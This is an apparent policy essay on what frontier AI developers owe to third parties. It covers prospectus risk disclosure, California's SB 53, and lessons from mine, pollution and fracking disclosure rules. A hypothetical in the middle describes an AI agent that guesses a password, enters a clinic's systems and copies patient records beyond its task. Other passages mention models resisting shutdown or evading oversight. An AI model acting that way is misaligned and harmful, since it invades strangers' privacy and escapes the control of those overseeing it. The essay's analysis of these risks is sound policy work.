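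The $1 billion damage cut-off for "catastrophic risk" is very high. An agent that broke into 1,000 small firms and cost each of them $500,000 would cause only half that much damage, though some of the firms might not survive. The cut-off is a reasonable trigger for the heaviest duties, but third parties may also need to know about risks that fall below it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has published a share prospectus, but OpenAI has not. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, amended it on November 2, and has traded on the Nasdaq since November 19. OpenAI filed confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that OpenAI then put its plans on hold and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing this year because of concerns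 about AI safety.

Anthropic's filing describes risks on 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or gain access to other people's systems against a user's intentions.

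Developers test for broadly the same dangers and report the results in system cards. A system card describes how one model behaved in tests, whereas Anthropic's prospectus covers the whole company and explains how each danger could affect its business. For example, Anthropic wrote that models developing too quickly for adequate safeguards "could adversely affect our business". Readers therefore need the system card to learn how likely a particular model is to break into a computer, and the prospectus to learn what would happen to the developer if it did.

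In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the entire insurance industry, has the capacity to cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anyone whom a model might injure has at least as much interest as shareholders in knowing whether its developer could pay for the harm. SB 53's list of contents for a transparency report does not include this information.

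Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic counts harms only if they could become costs to the company. He proposes that it also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harms to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, and found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills.

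Some of his examples, such as a fraud algorithm in the Netherlands and workers in Kenya who labelled toxic content, are weak evidence against Anthropic because they don't concern its products. An industry-wide register shows what can go wrong with AI in general, whereas a developer's statement should cover harm its own models could cause. His main point still stands, because the prospectus was not written for the third parties who bear the risk.

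Anthropic's legal form gives the proposal some support. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law also requires the company to issue a periodic statement on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort more than results. The company could turn the required statement into a report to third parties without waiting for a new law.

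Companies that go public commonly list many risks, and a company that has warned investors of a danger is harder to sue when it materialises, so the length of the risk section is not in itself a sign of candour. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but under SB 53 only California's attorney general can seek a penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

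### Two failures of one model

Suppose a manufacturer uses a frontier model to summarise a supply contract. The summary gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90, so the manufacturer cancels too late and has to pay $200,000 for another year of parts it doesn't need.

The manufacturer bears the loss. To avoid it, the manufacturer could have read the model's error rates before buying, had a lawyer check the summary, or negotiated a refund for serious mistakes. If it chose the cheapest model and checked nothing, it took a risk it was entitled to take. The developer owed it accurate information about errors, which it could use in an ordinary business decision.

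The next day the same model runs as an agent for the same manufacturer and is told to find out why a delivery is late. It guesses a password, enters the computers of a medical clinic that ordered from the same supplier, and copies a file containing the delivery schedule and 4,000 patient records. It then correctly reports to the manufacturer that the parts will arrive on Thursday.

The manufacturer is satisfied and has no reason to suspect anything. The clinic has no contract with the developer, has never seen the system card, and may not notice the break-in for months. The 4,000 patients are even further removed from the developer. If the developer's monitoring detects the intrusion, only the developer knows about it, and neither its customer nor its investors have suffered a loss that would force it to disclose the intrusion.

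Existing American law covers this case badly. According to CNA, every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Those laws would apply to the clinic once it discovered the breach. The break-in is far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk unless it leads to deaths or enormous losses. The SEC's rule on cyber incidents is mainly for companies whose own systems are attacked. If the agent had done the same thing in an internal test and reached only an empty server, the developer might have had no clear duty to tell anyone.

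How often the model exceeds its instructions matters to both the manufacturer and the clinic. The manufacturer can act on this information before signing a contract, but the clinic needs someone to tell it about an incident in time to change its passwords and warn its patients.

### What changes in the duty

| | Owed to customers | Owed to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fact would change a decision to buy or use the model | The model could seriously harm people outside, whatever this would cost the developer |
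| Addressee | The buyer | The public, and organisations that can act for those exposed |
| Language | Technical detail for the buyer's specialists | A plain account of who could suffer what harm, with the technical detail behind it |
| Timing | Before purchase and before important changes | Before people become exposed, which may be before release |
| Direct notice | Through the customer's account | To affected people whom the developer can identify |
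| Waiver by contract | Possible within limits | Not possible |

The duty to disclose can't depend on a sale, because a model can harm third parties while its developer is still testing it, as happened to Hugging Face in July. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the law requires a transparency report only when the developer deploys the model.

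Developers should address disclosures to the people who can act on them. Most patients can't act on an evaluation result, but a hospital's security team and the company that maintains its software can. Besides a score, they need to know which kinds of system the model can break into, which defences stopped it in tests, and when outsiders will have access to the model. A plain account also lets journalists, local officials and residents ask whether anyone has acted on the warning.

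Direct notice to third parties is useful mainly after an incident. Before one, a developer usually can't tell which third parties its model will harm, and people would soon stop reading letters sent to everyone who might be affected. The best it can do is warn the public. Once it knows that an agent has entered a clinic's computers, it can tell that clinic, and a notice on its own website is no longer enough. State breach laws already apply this principle to personal data, and the same reasoning holds when the agent damages a pump or deletes an archive.

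A customer can reasonably accept less information in return for a lower price, provided it understands what it is giving up. The clinic never had the chance to bargain, so a confidentiality clause between the developer and the manufacturer shouldn't prevent either from telling it about the break-in. Similarly, SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop employees responsible for handling safety incidents from reporting certain dangers to the authorities. But the statute does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government entity, so those two parties can agree to withhold information that the law would otherwise give to everyone else.

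### Would liability or insurance be enough?

If the clinic could make someone pay for its losses, customers and investors would have a reason to care about harm to strangers. In the example of the four developers, a law that made customers pay for all the harm their AI agents caused would raise the customers' share of the losses from 10% to 100%, and A, B and C would disclose again. The law wouldn't have to work perfectly, since any share above 40% would be enough.

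Liability for developers would work through investors. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an investment:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ (lambda) measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. A project with an expected return of $100 million, a σ of $40 million and a λ of 0.5 is worth 100 − 0.5 × 40 = $80 million to the investor. If the project also causes $50 million of expected harm to strangers, it is still worth $80 million to the investor, because E(X) leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. If courts make the company pay half the cost of that harm, the expected return falls to $75 million and the value to $55 million, assuming σ stays the same, so the investor has a financial reason to ask about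 the harm.

Insurers could strengthen this incentive by charging more for greater risks, refusing to cover some and requiring precautions, as they already do when insuring against cyberattacks. Tomei and colleagues make a good case that premiums would discourage developers from understating risks, though they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

Both mechanisms require the victim to know whom to sue. A clinic that never learns which agent copied its records can't bring a claim, so it bears the loss itself. To this extent, liability depends on disclosure and can't replace it.

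They also work worst for the largest harms, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its owners bear at most a tenth of it, the share at which none of the four developers disclosed. Anthropic itself says insurance can't fill a gap of that size. Insurers also rely on the premiums of many policyholders to cover the losses of a few, but when thousands of businesses build on the same model, one flaw could produce all the claims at once.

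An insurer can also ask for test results in confidence. That may lead to a safer model and a fairer premium, but the clinic would be no better informed. Liability may even discourage public disclosure. Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Lawyers for a company facing such suits will advise it to publish as little as it can. A legal duty to disclose removes that choice, so growing liability, if anything, strengthens the case for such a duty.

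### Could regulators read for everyone?

Few people want to study hacking evaluations, but a public agency can employ specialists to do it for them. The agency can also see material that would be dangerous to publish. It is probably a better reader of detailed test results than the public, and a developer shouldn't have to make every technical document understandable to everyone.

California has partly taken this route. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

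An agency that reviews disclosures on the public's behalf must be able to check them and act on them. SB 53 gives the office little ability to do either. The office receives summaries that the developers write themselves, and the legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The law sets no particular standard for the assessments and does not authorise the office to delay a release or stop a test that looks dangerous.

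The public must also be able to judge whether the agency is doing its job. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A reader could learn that several serious incidents had occurred, but not which developer was responsible or whether anyone had acted on an earlier warning.

Some protective steps are open only to the people at risk. A California official can't change a clinic's passwords or take its server offline, and if the clinic is in Norway, no California official is responsible for protecting it. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list victims among the recipients.

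## Evidence from industries where disclosure concerns bystanders

Studies of American factories, mines and gas wells suggest that disclosure can help bystanders, such as people who live next to a factory that pollutes the air, because buyers aren't the only ones who react to it. Companies in these industries came under pressure from investors, reporters and local campaigners, many of whom had never bought anything from them. It is less certain how much harm this pressure prevented.

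### Restaurant grades, where the reader is the customer

Restaurants are an easy case for disclosure, since the diners who read a hygiene grade are the people who would fall ill. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that show a restaurant's grade in its window. Diners see the card at the door, understand it at once and can walk to the next restaurant.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that after restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. Cities within the county adopted the cards at different dates, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had to show their grades with restaurants that did not yet have to. Diners' switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain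 the health improvement, so kitchens probably became cleaner too. The hospital result needs the most caution, because an outbreak unrelated to restaurants can also change the number of admissions.

The county had a grading system before it had the cards, so the cards mainly changed where the grade appeared. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 58% of restaurants received an A when the programme began and 83% did by 2003. Part of that rise may reflect generous grading, because inspectors became more likely to award scores just above a grade boundary once they knew customers would see the grade. The cards cost little, but the system relied on about 75,000 inspections in 2003.

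Leslie doubted that the lesson applies everywhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a similar report card for health plans might lead them to improve whatever the card measured, even if it measured the wrong things. An AI developer could likewise train its models to do well on the tests in a published scorecard.

### Factory emissions

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed toxic chemical must report how much of it they release into the environment or ship elsewhere as waste. Nobody had kept such a record before. The inventory covers routine releases but not accident scenarios, because disclosing those raises separate security problems.

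The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied whether journalists and investors learned anything new from them. For investors, he measured the abnormal return, which is the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected from the movement of the whole market. If the market rises by 1% and a chemical company that normally moves with it falls by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. Companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns when the figures came out, so the figures apparently contained bad news that was new to investors.

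A lower share price gives managers a reason to cut emissions, but it doesn't show that they did so. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), Bui noted that most existing research studied share prices, and instead used data on individual petroleum refineries to find out what the plants had done.

Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. The EPA has credited citizens' groups and the news media with analysing the figures and pushing industry to act. But the plants supply the figures themselves, and a reported fall can be much larger than the real one. Suppose ten plants each release and report 100 tonnes in the first year. The next year, three cut their releases to 80 tonnes each. Two release as much as before but report 60 tonnes each because they changed how they estimate it. One switches to an equally harmful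 chemical that isn't on the list and reports nothing. The reported total falls by 24%, from 1,000 to 760 tonnes, while the real total falls by only 6%.

Even a real fall in releases might have other causes, such as stricter pollution laws. In their study of gas wells, *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) describe the evidence on the inventory as mixed and hard to attribute to disclosure. Because no data exist from before the inventory, researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling. If an AI disclosure law is also the first source of data on the harm it is meant to reduce, nobody will be able to measure its effect properly. Legislators who want to know whether such a law works should have incident data collected before it takes effect.

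Neighbours reacted to the inventory too. After a 1998 change expanded the data, news coverage lowered the price of homes near the largest reported polluters, but only within about half a mile. Sanders, an economist who studied the same change, concluded that households had revised their beliefs about local pollution, contrary to earlier findings that the inventory didn't influence them. Disclosure helps people who are about to buy a house near a polluter, but those who already own one learn of the danger and lose money when they sell.

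Local newspapers probably matter as well. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that the press covered a plant's emissions more when more newspapers operated nearby. In her model, companies cut emissions in advance because they fear such coverage, so a newspaper can reduce emissions without reporting on them.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

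On April 5, 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about financial firms, that required mine owners registered with the SEC to include serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. The US companies among them also had to file a notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which inspectors reserve for the gravest hazards.

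These duties applied whether or not the information was material to investors. Berkshire Hathaway, a huge conglomerate that owns several mines through a subsidiary, had to report the mines' serious citations even if no investor would have changed a decision because of them.

All of these facts were already public. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had kept a database of inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, and it typically posted inspection results within 24 hours. But few people visited the site, and it was often hard to tell which parent company owned a mine. The law put the same facts under the parent company's name, in a place where investors and financial reporters already looked.

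Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to make these reports with mines whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. For example, if injuries fell by 20% at mines under the new duty and by 8% at the rest, they would attribute the 12-point gap to the duty, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

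Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the comparison mines, and injuries fell by 13%. The injury count covers only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept them off work for at least a week, because companies are less able to hide these. The reduction is roughly one such injury a year for every 500 full-time miners. But output per hour worked in coal mines fell by 7.1%, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

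Investors may explain part of the improvement. A company's shares lost an average of 0.41% relative to the market in the two days after it filed a danger notice. Before the law, orders that appeared only on the agency's website had produced no measurable reaction. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary of the research, adds that mutual funds' ownership of a company fell more than twice as much when an order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared on the website alone. The share-price evidence is fairly thin, because about three quarters of the companies never filed a danger notice and several of the results pass only a lenient statistical test.

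Mine inspectors, like the inspectors in Los Angeles, might have become more lenient once a citation had greater consequences. If they had downgraded serious violations to minor ones, minor citations should have risen, but those fell too. The disaster that led to the law is a harder problem, because public anger over it might have affected listed companies more than private ones. Christensen and colleagues checked this against the mining deaths of January 2006 and the safety law that followed, and found no difference between the two groups of mines.

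That check is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a difference in 2010. *Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017), a published discussion of the study, examines how securely the study identifies a cause and how far its results apply to other disclosures. Miners also have some ties to the company. They can complain to their employer or leave, while a clinic whose records an AI agent has copied can do neither.

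### Fracking and water quality

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into deep rock. It brings up large amounts of salty wastewater, which can pollute rivers if it leaks or spills. In 2010 American states began to require operators to disclose their names, the exact location of each new well and the chemicals in the fluid. Most disclosures went into FracFocus, a public online database, typically within 30 to 120 days of the start of drilling or the completion of the well. Operators could withhold the names of some chemicals as confidential business information.

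Bonetti and colleagues had better data than the researchers who studied the inventory, because government agencies and others had measured water quality for years before the rules. They used 325,351 measurements taken between 2006 and 2019 in 2,209 watersheds (areas that drain into a common outlet) across 16 states. They compared watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each state's rules took effect. Because the states acted at different dates, a single nationwide event couldn't easily explain the results.

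They looked at four salts typical of fracking wastewater. Concentrations fell by 9% to 14% relative to the comparison watersheds, although the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Pollution normally peaks three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater, and this peak shrank by 22%. Spills and other incidents also became less frequent in the four states with suitable data. Operators drilled slightly fewer wells, but most of the improvement came from more careful work.

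The disclosure forms list the chemicals that operators pump into a well, but the four salts come mainly from the deep rock. The water also improved about as much where operators made only small changes to their chemicals as where they made large ones. Operators seem to have handled their wastewater better because the forms drew attention to the wells, even though the forms didn't describe wastewater handling.

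Bonetti and colleagues found that after the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in areas that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in states with shorter filing deadlines. It improved further as FracFocus became easier to use. The environmental group SkyTruth had complained repeatedly about the database before FracFocus began publishing its chemical data in machine-readable form.

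The main doubt is whether public anger caused both the disclosure rules and the cleaner water. However, protests and news coverage rose only after the rules, and neither public pressure nor drilling activity predicted which states would act first. Controlling for other fracking rules made little difference to the result. The role of newspapers and campaigners is less certain, since places that have them may differ in other ways. The study also measures pollution, not illness. Earlier work by the same researchers found salt levels well below toxic limits, though they argue that even small increases can damage river life.

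Victims could rarely have obtained the same result in court, because several operators may work in one watershed and it is very difficult to prove whose wastewater polluted a river. Public pressure worked without that proof because campaigners could direct it at every operator in the area. This matters for AI because a victim may never learn which model was involved.

### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

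The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure fails. They mainly mean disclosures to ordinary people facing complicated and unfamiliar choices, such as mortgages, medical treatments and website terms. These disclosures work only if legislators choose the right facts, companies present them properly, and people read, understand and use them. Even someone who could manage one such document could not read them all. The professors think legislators keep adding new ones because disclosure costs the state little and provokes less opposition than rules about conduct.

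The last point fits California's turn from liability to transparency uncomfortably well, and few patients will ever read a system card.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had taken a more hopeful view in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They describe a cycle in which people receive information they can use and change their decisions because of it, which gives the company a reason to change its conduct. Disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make and those decisions matter to the company. Examples include a diner choosing a restaurant and a fund manager reading a mining company's quarterly report, even though the manager doesn't work in the mine.

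The mine study supports both sides. As the sceptics would expect, years of publication on a government website had left room for injuries to fall further. But the same facts had more effect once they reached people who could move money. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right that AI developers can't protect the public by giving everyone more to read. But their case is much weaker against disclosures that professionals read on other people's behalf. The successes described here may be unrepresentative, because researchers need good data to study a disclosure rule, and rules that come with good data may work better than most. Bonetti and colleagues caution that such rules don't always work and can have unintended consequences.

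### Who acted, and who could act on AI

| Who acted | Where | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Factories, mines | Shareholders of listed developers, such as Google's parent Alphabet and, since November 2026, Anthropic |
| Neighbours and local groups | Factories, gas wells | Advocacy groups, and security teams at exposed organisations |
| Press | Factories, gas wells | National and specialist reporters |
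| Inspectors and regulators | Restaurants, mines | State offices and the EU, with much less first-hand inspection |
| Managers | All four industries | Executives who approve tests and releases |

Investors are the most promising counterpart, at least for listed companies. Congress could require every listed developer to report critical safety incidents in its SEC filings whether or not they are material to investors, as it did with serious mine citations. Even a small fall in share price could cost a developer far more than a fine. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. A fall of 0.41%, the average after a mine's danger notice, would have taken about $8 billion off that value, whereas California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. But some AI investors might take evidence of a dangerous capability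 as a sign of a powerful product. The duty would also not cover OpenAI while it stays unlisted, just as the mine rule did not cover privately owned mines.

Neighbours are the hardest group to find an equivalent for in AI. Anti-fracking groups could find a well on a map and protest beside it, but an AI agent can damage a clinic on another continent, and its potential victims have no reason to know one another. Hospital associations and groups of water utilities could do some of what neighbours did if developers gave them facts relevant to their own systems. Machine-readable data would help them, as it helped SkyTruth.

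The comparison between mines and AI is weakest on inspection. Federal law requires at least two inspections a year at a surface mine and four at an underground one, so mine owners were disclosing inspectors' findings, while AI developers mostly disclose their own. Moving a developer's own account from its website into a financial report would make it easier to find but not more accurate.

AI catastrophes also differ from injuries, spills and food poisoning, which happen often enough for researchers to count them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and that disclosure cuts it to 1.74%, the same 13% reduction as in mine injuries. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would then rise from about 82% to 84%. Since a decade without one would be likely either way, we could learn almost nothing from it about whether disclosure had worked.

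Researchers could count lesser events, such as agents that enter computers without permission or escape from a test environment. Citations served as a similar indirect measure of safety in mining. Experts had disagreed about whether following the rules made miners safer, but Christensen and colleagues could compare citations with injuries. Nobody can yet compare minor AI incidents with catastrophes, so it is unclear whether a developer with few minor incidents is less likely to cause a major one.

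## Rules: what a published safety framework must say

Mine inspectors can cite violations because federal law sets out what mine owners must do, but frontier developers write most of their own safety rules. A commitment works as a rule only if it is specific enough for an outsider to tell when the developer has broken it.

### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has six parts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, came closer to having all six than most frameworks do. The table shows how it dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The entry on exceptions draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

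| Part | Question it answers | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | What triggers the rule? | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons |
| Evidence | Which tests count, and when? | Full tests once effective computing power has grown fourfold, or six months of improvements have accumulated |
| Safeguard | What must the developer then do? | Apply "ASL-3" protections, which should withstand persistent misuse and stop thieves who don't work for a state |
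| Decision-maker | Who answers for it? | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance and can order full tests |
| Exceptions | When may the developer depart from the rule? | When a competitor is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Changes | How will readers learn of a new version? | Through a public log |

The best feature of this rule was that Anthropic had to treat a model as above the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Without such a default, a developer can avoid a threshold by testing badly. The rule's weak point was the word "significantly". An outsider might have caught Anthropic skipping a test, but would have found it very hard to prove that a model's help was significant if Anthropic judged that it wasn't.

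### Aims, usage policies and forecasts

Safety frameworks also state aims, which readers can easily mistake for rules. For example, Anthropic wants a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme do. Anthropic (2026) calls goals of this kind "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets, so the company doesn't break a promise if it misses one.

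A usage policy sets rules for customers, not for the developer. Third parties need to know what the developer will do when a customer breaks those rules, for example by using a model for fraud.

A forecast states what the developer expects to happen. For models that could help a state's weapons programme, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said, "We expect this threshold will require the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards." Anthropic planned to add the details later, but according to Williams and Freund, it had not clearly defined those standards by the time it replaced the policy.

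A reader can tell these statements apart by asking what the developer would have to do to break each one. A statement is a rule only if that question has a clear answer.

### Making a vague commitment testable

Suppose a developer promises: "We will release models with advanced hacking capabilities only with appropriate safeguards." It could never clearly break this promise, because it decides for itself which capabilities are advanced and which safeguards are appropriate. A testable version might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

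1. The rule applies to any model that, with its safeguards off, breaks into at least 3 of 20 fully updated test networks without human help.
2. An outside team runs this test in the 30 days before release, with ten attempts per network. If it can't finish in time, the rule applies anyway.
3. Customers get the model only if a second outside team tries 1,000 times to obtain help with hacking and succeeds fewer than ten times.
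4. The chief safety officer decides whether the developer has met these conditions.
5. The board may waive the third condition for up to 30 days, but must publish its reasons before the release.
6. Changes take effect 30 days after the developer publishes them with reasons, and never apply to a model already under test.

If the model hacks into four networks and the second team succeeds 25 times, the developer cannot release the model without a published waiver. Anyone who has seen both results can tell whether the developer followed the rule.

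The rule could still be a bad one, because it doesn't cover a model that breaks into only two networks, and two may be enough to show that a hospital is in danger. But readers can argue for a lower number, which would be hard to do if the rule only said "appropriate".

### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and also to comply with it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects on which a developer must describe its approach:

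1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
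6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that the company follows these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight.

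The list covers every part of a rule except its exceptions, so a developer can put an exception in a footnote, or leave it out and decide on one later. The statute also requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject. On its face, a developer could address the third item by writing that it applies safeguards in proportion to the risk, which tells readers almost nothing.

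Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This is better than no disclosure, but it lets a change take effect before it is published. A developer could raise a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 10 that would have crossed the old one, and publish the change and its justification on July 1. Legislators could prevent this by requiring publication before a change takes effect, with an exception for changes that make the rules stricter.

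The Illinois law covers the same subjects and also has an annual review and a 30-day deadline, according to the National Law Review. Its framework duties begin in January 2028. The main difference is that every large developer must then hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether it has substantially complied, and publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report. Repeat violations can also carry larger penalties than in California. The audits could make vague wording embarrassing, because an auditor can check whether a team made 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard but has little to check if the framework promises only "appropriate" attempts.

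### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. It scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent.

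| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. This peer ceiling is three times the median score, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

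In the detailed results, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds. OpenAI had one of the few such thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when progress equivalent to the step between two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

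Companies also changed their rules in ways that were hard to track. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in hacking tests.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They scored what companies wrote, and the companies' practice may be better or worse. A company could also earn a high score for a clear threshold that was far too lax. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

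The exact ranking deserves little weight. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, whose assessment covers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic's score is also for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced. The gaps that all twelve companies share are firmer evidence, because they depend less on how generously someone reads a particular sentence.

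### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 2.2 described Anthropic's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the original policy was more explicit, stating that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, contains no such commitment.

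Anthropic published an explanation the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

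The announcement gave further reasons. Anthropic had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also cited slow government action and said that the research institute RAND considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

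These reasons are specific enough to argue with, and Anthropic gave them sooner than California's 30-day deadline would require. It was less clear about what it had removed. The announcement doesn't contain the word "pause", though Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

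Anthropic's website lists the versions of its safety framework, with marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, the most extensive rewrite. A table of old commitments and their replacements would have been readable even if a word-by-word comparison was not. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the new policy without explaining why.

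Such a table would have drawn attention to another change. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of doing all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, which was compressing two years of AI progress into one. It also removed the commitment that, once a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would make a full case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't hiding the subject. But readers had to compare two long documents to notice that it had raised a threshold its models were approaching.

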